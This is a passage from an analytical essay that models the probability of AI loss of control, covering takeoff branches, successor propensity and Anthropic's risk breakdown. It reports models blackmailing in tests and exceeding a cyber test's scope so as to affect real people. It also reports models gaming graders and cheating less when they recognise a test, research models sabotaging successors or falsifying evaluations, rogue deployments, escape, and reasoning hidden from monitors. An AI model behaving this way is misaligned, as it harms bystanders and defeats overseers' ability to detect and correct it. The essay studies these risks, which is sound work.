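Using a single m also assumes that faster AI research improves every dangerous capability equally, which is unlikely, since some depend on physical trials or scarce data. For its August report, Anthropic looked at whether AI was speeding up other fields of technology. As Mowshowitz recounts, one interviewee thought that robotics research was going about 10% faster. In biotechnology, language models were not yet affecting the development cycle much, mainly because of physical bottlenecks. The robotics estimate is weak evidence, since it is one person's guess and concerns research rather than the danger from robots, but it is far below the estimates for AI research itself.

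Suppose half of the starting hazard of 0.5% a year comes from pathways that depend on hacking, where m is 2, and the other half comes from pathways that depend on robots, where m is 1.1. The three-year probability is then 13.3%. Applying an m of 2 to everything gives 20.3%, which is much too high. Applying the average m, 1.55, gives 10.6%, which is too low because it understates how quickly the hazard from hacking grows. By the end of the third year, the hacking pathways have a hazard rate of 16% a year and the robot pathways only 2.5%.

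Two multipliers, one for pathways that need only software and one for pathways that need physical work, would probably capture most of the difference between pathways. An analyst could give every pathway its own multiplier, but most of those multipliers would be guesses.

### Capabilities that rise together

The pathways are not independent, with or without separate multipliers. If AI research speeds up more than expected, many capabilities will arrive ahead of schedule in the same year. An analyst who estimates each one separately and combines the results as if they were unrelated will miss this correlation.

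Suppose hacking, deception and the ability to operate without human help each have a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous level within a year. If they are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose they share a cause. Research has a 20% chance of accelerating sharply, in which case each capability has an 80% chance of reaching the dangerous level. Otherwise each has a 5% chance. The overall chance for each one is still 20%, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the chance that all three reach that level is now about 10%, roughly 13 times as high as before. The chance that at least one does falls from 49% to 31%, because they now tend to reach it together.

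The shared cause can therefore raise or lower an estimate, depending on the pathway. If any one of the capabilities would be enough for a disaster, treating them as independent overstates the risk. But many loss-of-control scenarios require several at once. A system that escapes from a laboratory, for example, has to get past security, avoid the monitors and then keep itself running. Multiplying three separate probabilities would greatly understate the risk of that scenario. Several capabilities arriving together would also be harder to handle, because the same security and testing staff would have to deal with all of them.

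Because the capabilities share a cause, the early arrival of one is also evidence that the others will arrive early. In this example, if hacking reaches the dangerous level within the year, the chance that research is accelerating sharply rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance for each of the other two capabilities rises from 20% to 65%.

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, an analyst who forecasts each capability independently would have had no reason to change the forecast for biological weapons. An analyst who uses a shared multiplier m would have moved that forecast earlier, though perhaps only slightly, because the improvement in hacking may have had causes specific to that skill.

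Analysts usually build this into a model by simulation. They draw one value of m from the plausible range, scale it down for the slower pathways, work out when each capability would arrive, and calculate the risk for that case. They repeat this a few thousand times with new values of m and average the results, so the estimate includes cases where all the capabilities arrive early. Each run should also draw values for growth in computing power and investment, because that growth affects all the capabilities at once.

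## Counting it as a separate takeoff term

A simulation over m covers only the paces the analyst puts into it, and the measured range for late 2026 ends at about 2.3. The third method models a takeoff as a separate branch. In the ordinary branch, progress may be faster than it used to be but stays within the measured range. In the takeoff branch, automated research compounds, so each generation of AI systems speeds up work on the next. The analyst multiplies each branch's estimated probability by the estimated risk in that branch, then adds the two results.

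### The two-branch formula

Let p be the probability that a takeoff begins within the period. Then

P(loss of control) = (1 − p) × risk in the ordinary branch + p × risk in the takeoff branch

Suppose p is 10% and the risk given a takeoff is 40%. Both numbers are invented, like the rest of the worked example. With the normal pace in the ordinary branch, the three-year probability is

0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.4%

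The takeoff branch supplies nearly half of this, although nine futures in ten never enter it. If AI doubles the pace in the ordinary branch, the probability is

0.9 × 20.3% + 0.1 × 40% = 22.3%

and the takeoff branch supplies less than a fifth.

The baseline sets m to 1.7 in the ordinary branch, which gives 15.9%. Changing one input at a time from there shows which input matters most.

| Input | Low and high values | Three-year probability |
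|---|---|---|
| m in the ordinary branch | 1.2 and 2.3 | 9.8% and 31.9% |
| Chance of a takeoff | 2% and 40% | 13.7% and 23.9% |
| Risk given a takeoff | 10% and 90% | 12.9% and 20.9% |

The ordinary pace affects the total most, because that branch has most of the probability and the hazard rate compounds there for three years. But this ranking depends on p, the chance of a takeoff. If p is 40%, raising the risk within a takeoff from 10% to 90% raises the total from 11.9% to 43.9%, a larger change than either of the other inputs can produce. So an analyst needs a careful estimate of how dangerous a takeoff would be only if they think one is likely.

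### Why a large multiplier is not enough

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes what the takeoff branch is meant to cover. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company calls the most acute version of the threat "a transition to super-exponential progress in AI capability", in which automated research compounds and produces "something like a 10³–10¹⁰× effective scaleup within a year". A doubled pace may be an early warning of this transition, but it isn't evidence that the transition has begun.

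These figures are amounts of growth but are easily mistaken for speeds. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, then 10³ is about 3.1 years of normal progress and 10¹⁰ is about 10.5. The acute version therefore corresponds to an m of roughly 3 to 10. The bottom of that range is close to the highest present pace that wouldn't surprise METR.

Putting 3.1 and 10.5 into the multiplier formula gives probabilities of 1.8% and 63% over one year, starting from the first day of the worked example. The width of that range is a reason for caution, but a more serious one is that the formula ties the hazard rate to the level of capability alone, so faster progress means less time at each level and less danger from it. At an m of 10.5, AI makes a normal year's worth of progress in five weeks, and the formula counts only five weeks of danger from it. That makes sense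 if each day at a given level brings the same small chance of disaster, but much less sense if the danger comes from the speed. At that pace, Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are three to six months apart, would be separated by about 2.6 to 5.2 years' worth of progress.

The formula also holds propensity, access and safeguards at their first-day levels. This is a tolerable simplification when progress is 1.5 times as fast, since people can still test a model before its successor replaces it. Eth and Davidson warn that in a takeoff, technical and legal safeguards that were adequate at the start could quickly become inadequate. Their argument requires only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not a sudden jump in ability. They add that many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or the computing power used in a training run, and a software-driven takeoff could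 advance far without changing either.

An analyst can't use data from modest speed-ups to work out when tests, oversight and institutions would stop working. A separate term doesn't solve this problem, but it expresses the uncertainty as one number that readers can see and dispute, whereas extrapolating a fitted curve hides it.

### What the early warning is worth

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment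 is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the prospectus statement is about where the company's research is heading and the system card is about a single model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the system card's conclusion because it came so soon after METR had estimated a pace of about twice normal.

How far this should raise p depends on how often the pace would double without a takeoff. Suppose p was 10% beforehand and every takeoff passes through a doubled pace first. If 30% of the futures without a takeoff also reach a doubled pace, then observing one raises p to

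0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%

If 60% of them do, p rises only to 16%. The second case looks closer to the truth, since AI can double the pace through a one-off gain in researchers' productivity that doesn't compound. An expected doubling is also weaker evidence than an observed one.

### Forecasts of full automation

A software-driven takeoff probably requires AI to do nearly all of the research, so p is roughly the probability of full automation within the period times the probability that automated research then compounds. Most published forecasts are about the first probability.

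The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most detailed public model. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its model first forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the level an Automated Coder would need. METR measures the horizon, but the forecasters choose the required level, and their choice greatly affects the forecast.

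Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of this change came from data. New models had stayed on a fast trend in their horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. On a simple exponential trend, that removes about 1.6 doublings of four months each, or a little over six months, so a judgement about one model could account for a good part of the change.

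The group knows about this weakness. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards as effective compute grows. The forecasters therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. They prefer uplift, and they forecast it by estimating how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extending the trend. If engineers now work three times as fast, one doubling takes them to five times and the next to nine. Uplift is closer to what a takeoff model needs, but companies mostly estimate it by asking their staff, and the forecasters still have to decide how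 much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

By August, these changes had made the group's dates only slightly earlier. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived an m of 1.7 from it, which put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

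This forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so to estimate p, an analyst has to multiply it by the chance that companies and governments don't arrange one. It also relies heavily on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The authors published quickly because of the urgency and accepted that there might be modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

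The group's earlier comparison with its scenario gave a very different result. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. The February and November results don't quite contradict each other, since the first covers many predictions and the second covers only the speed-up that AI causes. Still, because the forecast can move by a year in one season, a risk model should use a wide range of takeoff dates.

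Other forecasts point the same way but use simpler methods. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He argued that a technological trend was continuing and might speed up. This milestone is easier to reach than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a model could train a successor unaided and still do it worse or more slowly than a team that includes people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The automation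 data are real, but extending the trend assumes that the last tasks, which may be the messiest, will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

The more cautious forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's central estimates imply a much larger speedup. This is evidence against caution about how soon AI will automate research, but weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

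### Whether automated research would compound

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it could happen fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted version. She starts from the doubled pace and infers how much help researchers must be getting. Because hardware and experiments limit the effect of labour, everyone would have to work about four to nine times as fast to double the pace. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months at the higher pace the necessary speed-up is probably closer to ten times.

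Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which matches the calculation surprisingly well. This match isn't strong support, though, because people misjudge how much AI helps them and the calculation could easily have come out at 5 or 20.

Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The main reason to doubt this is that easy discoveries run out, so AI's help has to keep growing even to hold the pace at double. If that help levelled off, progress would drift back towards its old rate. An ordinary branch with m fixed at 2 for three years therefore already assumes that AI's help grows just fast enough to maintain that pace.

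In Eth and Davidson's takeoff model, only the growth rates of software efficiency and research staff come from data. The model assumes full automation, fixed hardware and companies that keep pursuing their short-term interests. Even under those assumptions, the returns to research are too uncertain to give a clear answer. Holding hardware fixed probably makes the model understate takeoff, since companies would keep buying chips, but leaving out any deliberate slowdown makes it overstate takeoff.

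Tom Davidson returned to the question after METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps two conclusions apart. The assessment strongly supports earlier full automation, but it gives only moderate support to the idea that automated research would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers the evidence for each:

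- *From better models to more research labour.* A moderate rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index brought a large rise in useful labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
- *From more labour to more total research effort.* Some economists have argued that a shortage of computing power would cancel out extra labour almost completely. Labour has accelerated and compute growth has not, yet progress has roughly doubled, which rules out the strictest versions of this view. Compute could still become the limit later, especially if the best new algorithms appear only at larger scales.
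- *From more effort to better models.* Some recent progress came from advances that were easier to make than expected, such as those in reinforcement learning. That makes this link look slightly stronger too.

The first and third stages trade off against each other. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration would most naturally explain it by saying that research effort now yields more than before. Under either explanation, part of the loop is stronger. In the revised version, published six days later, Davidson gives this as one reason why the same evidence should make people expect both earlier automation and a greater chance of compounding.

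The argument about economists needs a qualification, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period METR studied, even if no faster than before. A doubling under those conditions shows that labour can help while compute grows, but not how far labour alone could go if compute stood still. Davidson's conclusion that it "could go either way" is suitably modest, and it also fits the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is getting stronger but isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

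Suppose there is a 60% chance of full automation within three years and a 50% chance that it compounds. These figures are loose translations of "likely" and "could go either way". Multiplying them gives a p of 30%, three times the figure in the example. With m at 1.7 in the ordinary branch and the risk given a takeoff still at 40%, the three-year probability is 21.2%. A 30% chance that governments or companies deliberately prevent a takeoff would cut p to 21% and the total to 18.8%.

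Agreement among the November forecasts should not make anyone much more confident in these numbers, because Lifland and colleagues, Cotra, and Davidson all start from the same METR assessment of one company. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, all of their forecasts are wrong.

### The risk within a takeoff

We can measure almost nothing that would help estimate the risk given a takeoff. No takeoff has happened, and tests of present models describe systems that a takeoff would replace within months. Published statements mostly give the direction of the effect or the writer's impression of the risk. Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, calls impacts of the largest size "at least plausible" if AI automates nearly everything people do in key fields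 of research, but gives no likelihood for them. Mowshowitz expects that a takeoff this soon would probably kill everyone, but supports this with a general view of the problem rather than a calculation.

Some warnings combine the probability of a takeoff with the risk given one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted in a November interview that very rapid progress was coming and that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. This prediction already includes Christiano's view of whether a takeoff will occur, so an analyst who treated it as the risk given a takeoff and multiplied it by p would count that uncertainty twice.

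Estimates of catastrophe can also include disasters other than loss of control. Anthropic's list of what could go wrong includes an authoritarian government that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and uses it for war and surveillance. People would still control the AI systems in that case. The worked example counts only Bounded and Strict loss of control, so a forecaster's "chance that a takeoff goes badly" is an upper limit for the input.

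Asking forecasters to estimate the parts of the number separately can show where they disagree. A risk of 40%, for example, might come from a 50% chance that the systems at the end of a takeoff would act harmfully and an 80% chance that nobody could stop them if they did. Both parts are still judgements, so until someone has better evidence, an estimate should show the result for a wide range, such as 10% to 90%. With p at 30% and m at 1.7, that range gives a total of 12% to 36%.

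### Drawing the line between the branches

Both inputs to the takeoff term are judgements, so someone who wants a particular total can usually find a pair that produces it. The multiplier method has the same weakness, because the shape of its hazard curve is also a judgement, though one that is harder to see. A difficulty more specific to the takeoff term is that progress can accelerate gradually, with no natural boundary between ordinary progress and takeoff.

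An observable definition solves part of this problem. The analyst could define a takeoff as growth of at least 1,000-fold in effective compute within 12 months, which is the bottom of Anthropic's range and an average m of about 3.1. This definition would detect a takeoff late, which was also the complaint against OpenAI's lagging indicator. Lateness is a serious fault in a rule meant to trigger safeguards, but it does little harm in a forecast, where the definition only has to let people agree afterwards on whether a takeoff happened.

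The pace will be hard to measure. METR's analyses of the AECI gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so forecasters could hardly use the index to tell an m of 2.5 from one of 3.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Forecasters would need to agree in advance on which index to use and what to do if it saturates.

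The ordinary branch should contain only the paces expected if no takeoff occurs, with m capped at the line. Otherwise, the analyst counts the same acceleration twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that m will be 1.7 and a 10% chance of a takeoff with an m of 5. The average is about 2. Using 2 in the ordinary branch and then adding the takeoff term would give 22.3%, instead of the correct 15.9%.

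The cap also lets the analyst check whether the two branches are consistent, which the two-branch formula doesn't show by itself. In the worked example, a constant m of 2.5 gives a three-year risk of 40%, and an m of 3 gives 71%. With the line at 3.1, the fastest "ordinary" futures would therefore be more dangerous than a takeoff. Timing may explain part of this, because a takeoff that begins near the end of the third year has little time to cause harm within the period. If timing doesn't explain all of it, the analyst has to raise the risk given a takeoff, make the hazard curve less steep at high capability, or lower the line.

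Moving the line between the ordinary and takeoff branches changes the total risk less when the risk is similar on either side. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from an ordinary branch at 13.2% to a takeoff branch at 40% adds 2.7 points to the total. If the analyst had instead given the borderline cases a 25% risk in either branch, moving them would not change the total.

Where many futures lie near the line, a third branch is better than an argument about which of two they belong to. Davidson expects that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never compounded, and thinks society couldn't handle that either. Suppose research goes at 1.7 times the normal pace for 18 months, AI then automates it fully, and m stays at 3 for the other 18 months. The three-year risk is 28%, about halfway between the other two branches. With a 40% chance of no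 full automation, a 30% chance of automation that doesn't compound and a 30% chance of a takeoff, the total becomes

0.4 × 13.2% + 0.3 × 28% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%

The two-branch version gave 21% for the same beliefs, because it treated automation without compounding as though it left the pace at 1.7.

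## Propensity: the model that does the research and the models it builds

Every total so far has held propensity at its first-day level, which assumes that each new system is exactly as likely to act harmfully as the one before. This made the three methods easier to compare, but it makes one error easy to miss. When a system does AI research, most of the danger lies in what a later system could do, so multiplying the harm that later system could cause by the present system's propensity gives the wrong answer.

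### Whose propensity to use

Suppose a research model is honest and obedient, so its propensity is close to zero. Its own product of capability and propensity is then close to zero too, which is correct for that model. But its work may bring forward a successor whose propensity nobody has measured. The indirect part of the estimate has to use the successor's propensity:

contribution = A₁ × p₁ × f₁ + ΔA₂ × p₂ × f₂

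A₁ is the probability that the research model is able to cause loss of control, p₁ is its propensity, and f₁ is the chance that it has the access it needs and the safeguards fail. A₂, p₂ and f₂ are the same quantities for the successor. ΔA₂ is how much the research raises the chance that an able successor exists within the period.

With invented numbers for three years, let the research model have a 1% chance of being able, a propensity of 0.1% and an f₁ of 50%. Its direct contribution is 0.0005%. Without AI doing research, there is a 20% chance that an able successor arrives in time, and with it the chance is 50%. If the successor's propensity is 10% and f₂ is also 50%, the indirect contribution is

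0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5%

An analyst who gave the successor the research model's propensity of 0.1% would get 0.015%, which is a hundred times too low.

The 10% could be an average. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the successor behaves like the research model and a 20% chance that something goes wrong in training and leaves the successor with a propensity of 50%. The average is then about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the bad case, so measuring the research model's behaviour more precisely would barely change the estimate. The analyst needs to know how likely propensity is to change between one model and the next.

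Propensity may depend on ability, which changes. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its August Risk Report that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Mowshowitz shares this concern because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught may not try anything until it is confident of success, which could be well after it gains the ability. A weak model's low propensity may therefore partly reflect its weakness, and p₂ could jump at about the same time as A₂.

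### How a well-behaved model could build a badly behaved one

The successor can turn out misaligned even if no human or AI wants it to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways training could accidentally produce a misaligned model. Some leave traces in the later stages of training, where a developer could find them. For example, training might directly reward a bad behaviour, or reward a fairly harmless one that develops into something worse in other settings.

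Other causes are harder to see. Bad behaviour learned from the text a model is first trained on can survive later training, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail in some tests. Training examples that each look harmless can also teach bad behaviour in combination. In Anthropic's theoretical example, rewarding long-term planning might produce a model that seeks power, even though every rewarded outcome was benign. Finally, a model could hide its aims and deliberately produce data that looks good.

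The planning example matters most here because a research model building a better successor would probably try to improve the successor's long-term planning. The research model could follow every instruction and still raise p₂. Anthropic checked its training environments for incentives to seek power and found nothing concerning, but its broader check for faulty environments missed some until the model had trained on them.

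An AI could also cause harm through carelessness. Anthropic's February threat model for sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August versions exclude honest mistakes. Mowshowitz relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI that isn't misaligned under the August definition could still create a misaligned model by training it sloppily. Mowshowitz also points to the failures at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, where much of the harm was incidental, including damage to the training pipeline. An analyst who adopts the newer definition should therefore count such mistakes elsewhere, most naturally in p₂.

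### When the research model is itself misaligned

A misaligned research model can also do direct harm, because it helps to decide how the company trains and judges its successors. Of the eight pathways that Anthropic listed in February and kept in much the same form in August, five run through research:

- doing weaker work than it could across safety research in general;
- undermining particular pieces of safety research;
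- leaving hidden flaws in code that would help a later misaligned model;
- corrupting the data used to train later models;
- undermining research at other AI developers.

The other three are escape from the company's control, running unnoticed inside its systems, and interference in government decisions. Even a model with no skill at hacking could therefore have several ways to cause harm if it was good at research and people relied on its work.

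A model's access grows with that reliance. In April, Anthropic wrote that limits on Mythos Preview's access were not enough to rule out any of the pathways it considered. It thought serious harm was very unlikely while people heavily review a model's work, but more of a concern once models routinely carry out large technical projects with little oversight. Automating research means moving from the first situation to the second.

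In the numerical example, suppose that the research model has a 5% chance of trying to corrupt its successor and that 20% of such attempts would succeed. The chance of a corrupted successor is then 1%. If a corrupted successor has a propensity of 90% instead of 10%, the average becomes

p₂ = 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 10.8%

The risk from the successor is now 0.5 × 0.108 × 0.5 = 2.7%. Without AI research it would have been 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%, so research automation adds 1.7 percentage points. About 1.5 points come from the earlier arrival of capable systems and 0.2 from sabotage. Sabotage would add more than earlier arrival if the chance of a corrupted successor exceeded 7.5%.

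The analyst should count the 0.2 points only once. If the estimate already has an entry for sabotage, perhaps one that uses Anthropic's method of a proportional increase in later risk, p₂ should stay at 10%. A research model could also falsify the tests people use to judge its successor, which would raise f₂.

### Anthropic's breakdown of expected harm

The August report contains the most formal published treatment of misalignment risk at an AI company. It applies the word "misaligned" to computations rather than whole models. As Mowshowitz quotes the definition, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The same model can therefore run misaligned computations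 in one situation and not in another.

Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards do not prevent. It divides the part it analyses into three types of misalignment:

risk = R(known) + R(unknown, pervasive) + R(unknown, context-dependent)

Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each R is a product:

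R = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Anthropic then makes a separate claim about each part.

| Type of misalignment | Chance and expected harm | Mitigation of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

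To cover what the sum leaves out, Anthropic also argues that its eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. He also rejects the "somewhat likely" in the middle row, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection, which makes it hard to mitigate. This is a good objection, and it means the row depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

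The terms are also not independent. Much of the argument relies on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deceive or get around the company's oversight). If that is wrong, Anthropic could be underestimating how often misalignment occurs and overestimating how much of the harm it would prevent. For example, if the chance of a certain type of misalignment is 10% rather than 1%, and the unmitigated share of harm is 90% rather than 30%, the risk is 30 times as high, even if the potential harm is the same.

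This claim is also becoming harder to support. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a note from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A clean monitoring record is therefore less reassuring, although a greater ability to conceal reasoning does not make a model more inclined to do so.

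Automated research is outside this sum because Anthropic treats it as a separate threat. The separation helps to avoid double counting, but it can leave out a well-behaved research model, which adds almost nothing to the misalignment sum and may be below the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns of models that develop dangerous goals while heavily automating research, but the sum has no term for this combination. An analyst could add one by multiplying ΔA₂ by the successor's propensity, the expected harm and the share left unmitigated.

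### The limit that research removes

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, METR, October 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

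The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

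METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had reached a similar position about AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

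Both judgements therefore depend on A, the part of the product that AI research is meant to increase. Suppose A could grow tenfold before Anthropic's risk stopped being low. In the worked example, where A doubles with each year's worth of normal progress, that margin would last 3.3 years at the normal pace, or just under two years if m is 1.7. Nobody knows the real margin, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a developer might not notice when it had run out.

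The product would stay small if propensity or safeguards improved quickly enough to replace the lost limit, but the October review gives little reason to rely on either yet. A rating of "low" that depends on weak models should come with an estimate of how long they will stay weak.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

A developer could argue that its earlier models behaved well and that it trains new ones in much the same way. Anthropic used this argument for Mythos Preview but gave it less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It had also deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not easily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had limited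 confidence that the result would carry over.

Faster research weakens the continuity argument further. If a company keeps the same release schedule while the rate of progress doubles, each new model differs more from the last. Releasing models more often would keep these differences small, but would leave less time to observe each model in use.

Concerning behaviour has also carried over from one model to the next. In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model but noted that, like Opus 4.6, it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. That summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the later Claude Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in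 nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in previous system cards. The same propensity can do much more damage in a more capable model.

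In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested whether training older Claude models in one situation affected their behaviour in another. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

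Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some kinds of training generalize much better than others. A high score on a familiar test doesn't show which kind a developer has used.

In an experiment Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. The model then cheated in new settings too, but mainly where there was a grader or score to exploit, and elsewhere it still looked fairly well aligned. It cheated significantly less on one coding test when the instructions presented it as a test for cheating. The limited spread is reassuring, but a developer who ran the coding test only with those instructions would have underestimated the problem.

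*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging result on newer methods. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

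This suggests that AI research could lower p₂ as well as raise A₂. But size is only one way a successor may differ, and all ten problems already had public tests. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets their errors pass. Predicting how a much more capable successor will behave is probably one of those tasks. evhub (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, takes a similarly divided view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calling most current models "pretty well aligned" but remaining seriously worried about future alignment.

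None of this settles whether propensity will rise or fall, so a risk model should allow for both. With m at 1.7, the worked example gives a three-year probability of 13.2% if propensity stays the same. If propensity falls by 10% with each year's worth of normal progress, the probability is 9.1%, and if it rises by 10%, 18.5%. If developers relied only on lowering propensity to keep the hazard rate at its starting level, they would have to halve propensity about every seven months.

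## Whether faster progress raises the risk: time for protective work

Every estimate so far has treated faster progress as more dangerous. In the worked example, that conclusion depends on stopping the estimate at a fixed date. Doubling the pace raised the three-year probability from 4.9% to 20.3% because AI made six years' worth of normal progress in that time instead of three. Suppose we instead stop the estimate when AI has made three years' worth of progress, whenever that happens. At m = 2 this takes 18 months, and the cumulative hazard is

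0.005 × (2³ − 1) / (2 ln 2) = 0.025

The probability is 2.5%, about half the baseline, because AI passes through the same levels of capability and spends half as long at each.

A government planning for the next three years needs the fixed-date figure. The fixed-level figure is useful to someone who wants to know the chance of reaching a certain level safely, but it excludes any risk after that. Reaching the level sooner is safer only if the hazard rate then falls. If AI stopped improving at that level and the hazard rate stayed at 4% a year for the other 18 months, the three-year probability would be 8.2%.

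### Risks that build up with time and risks of transition

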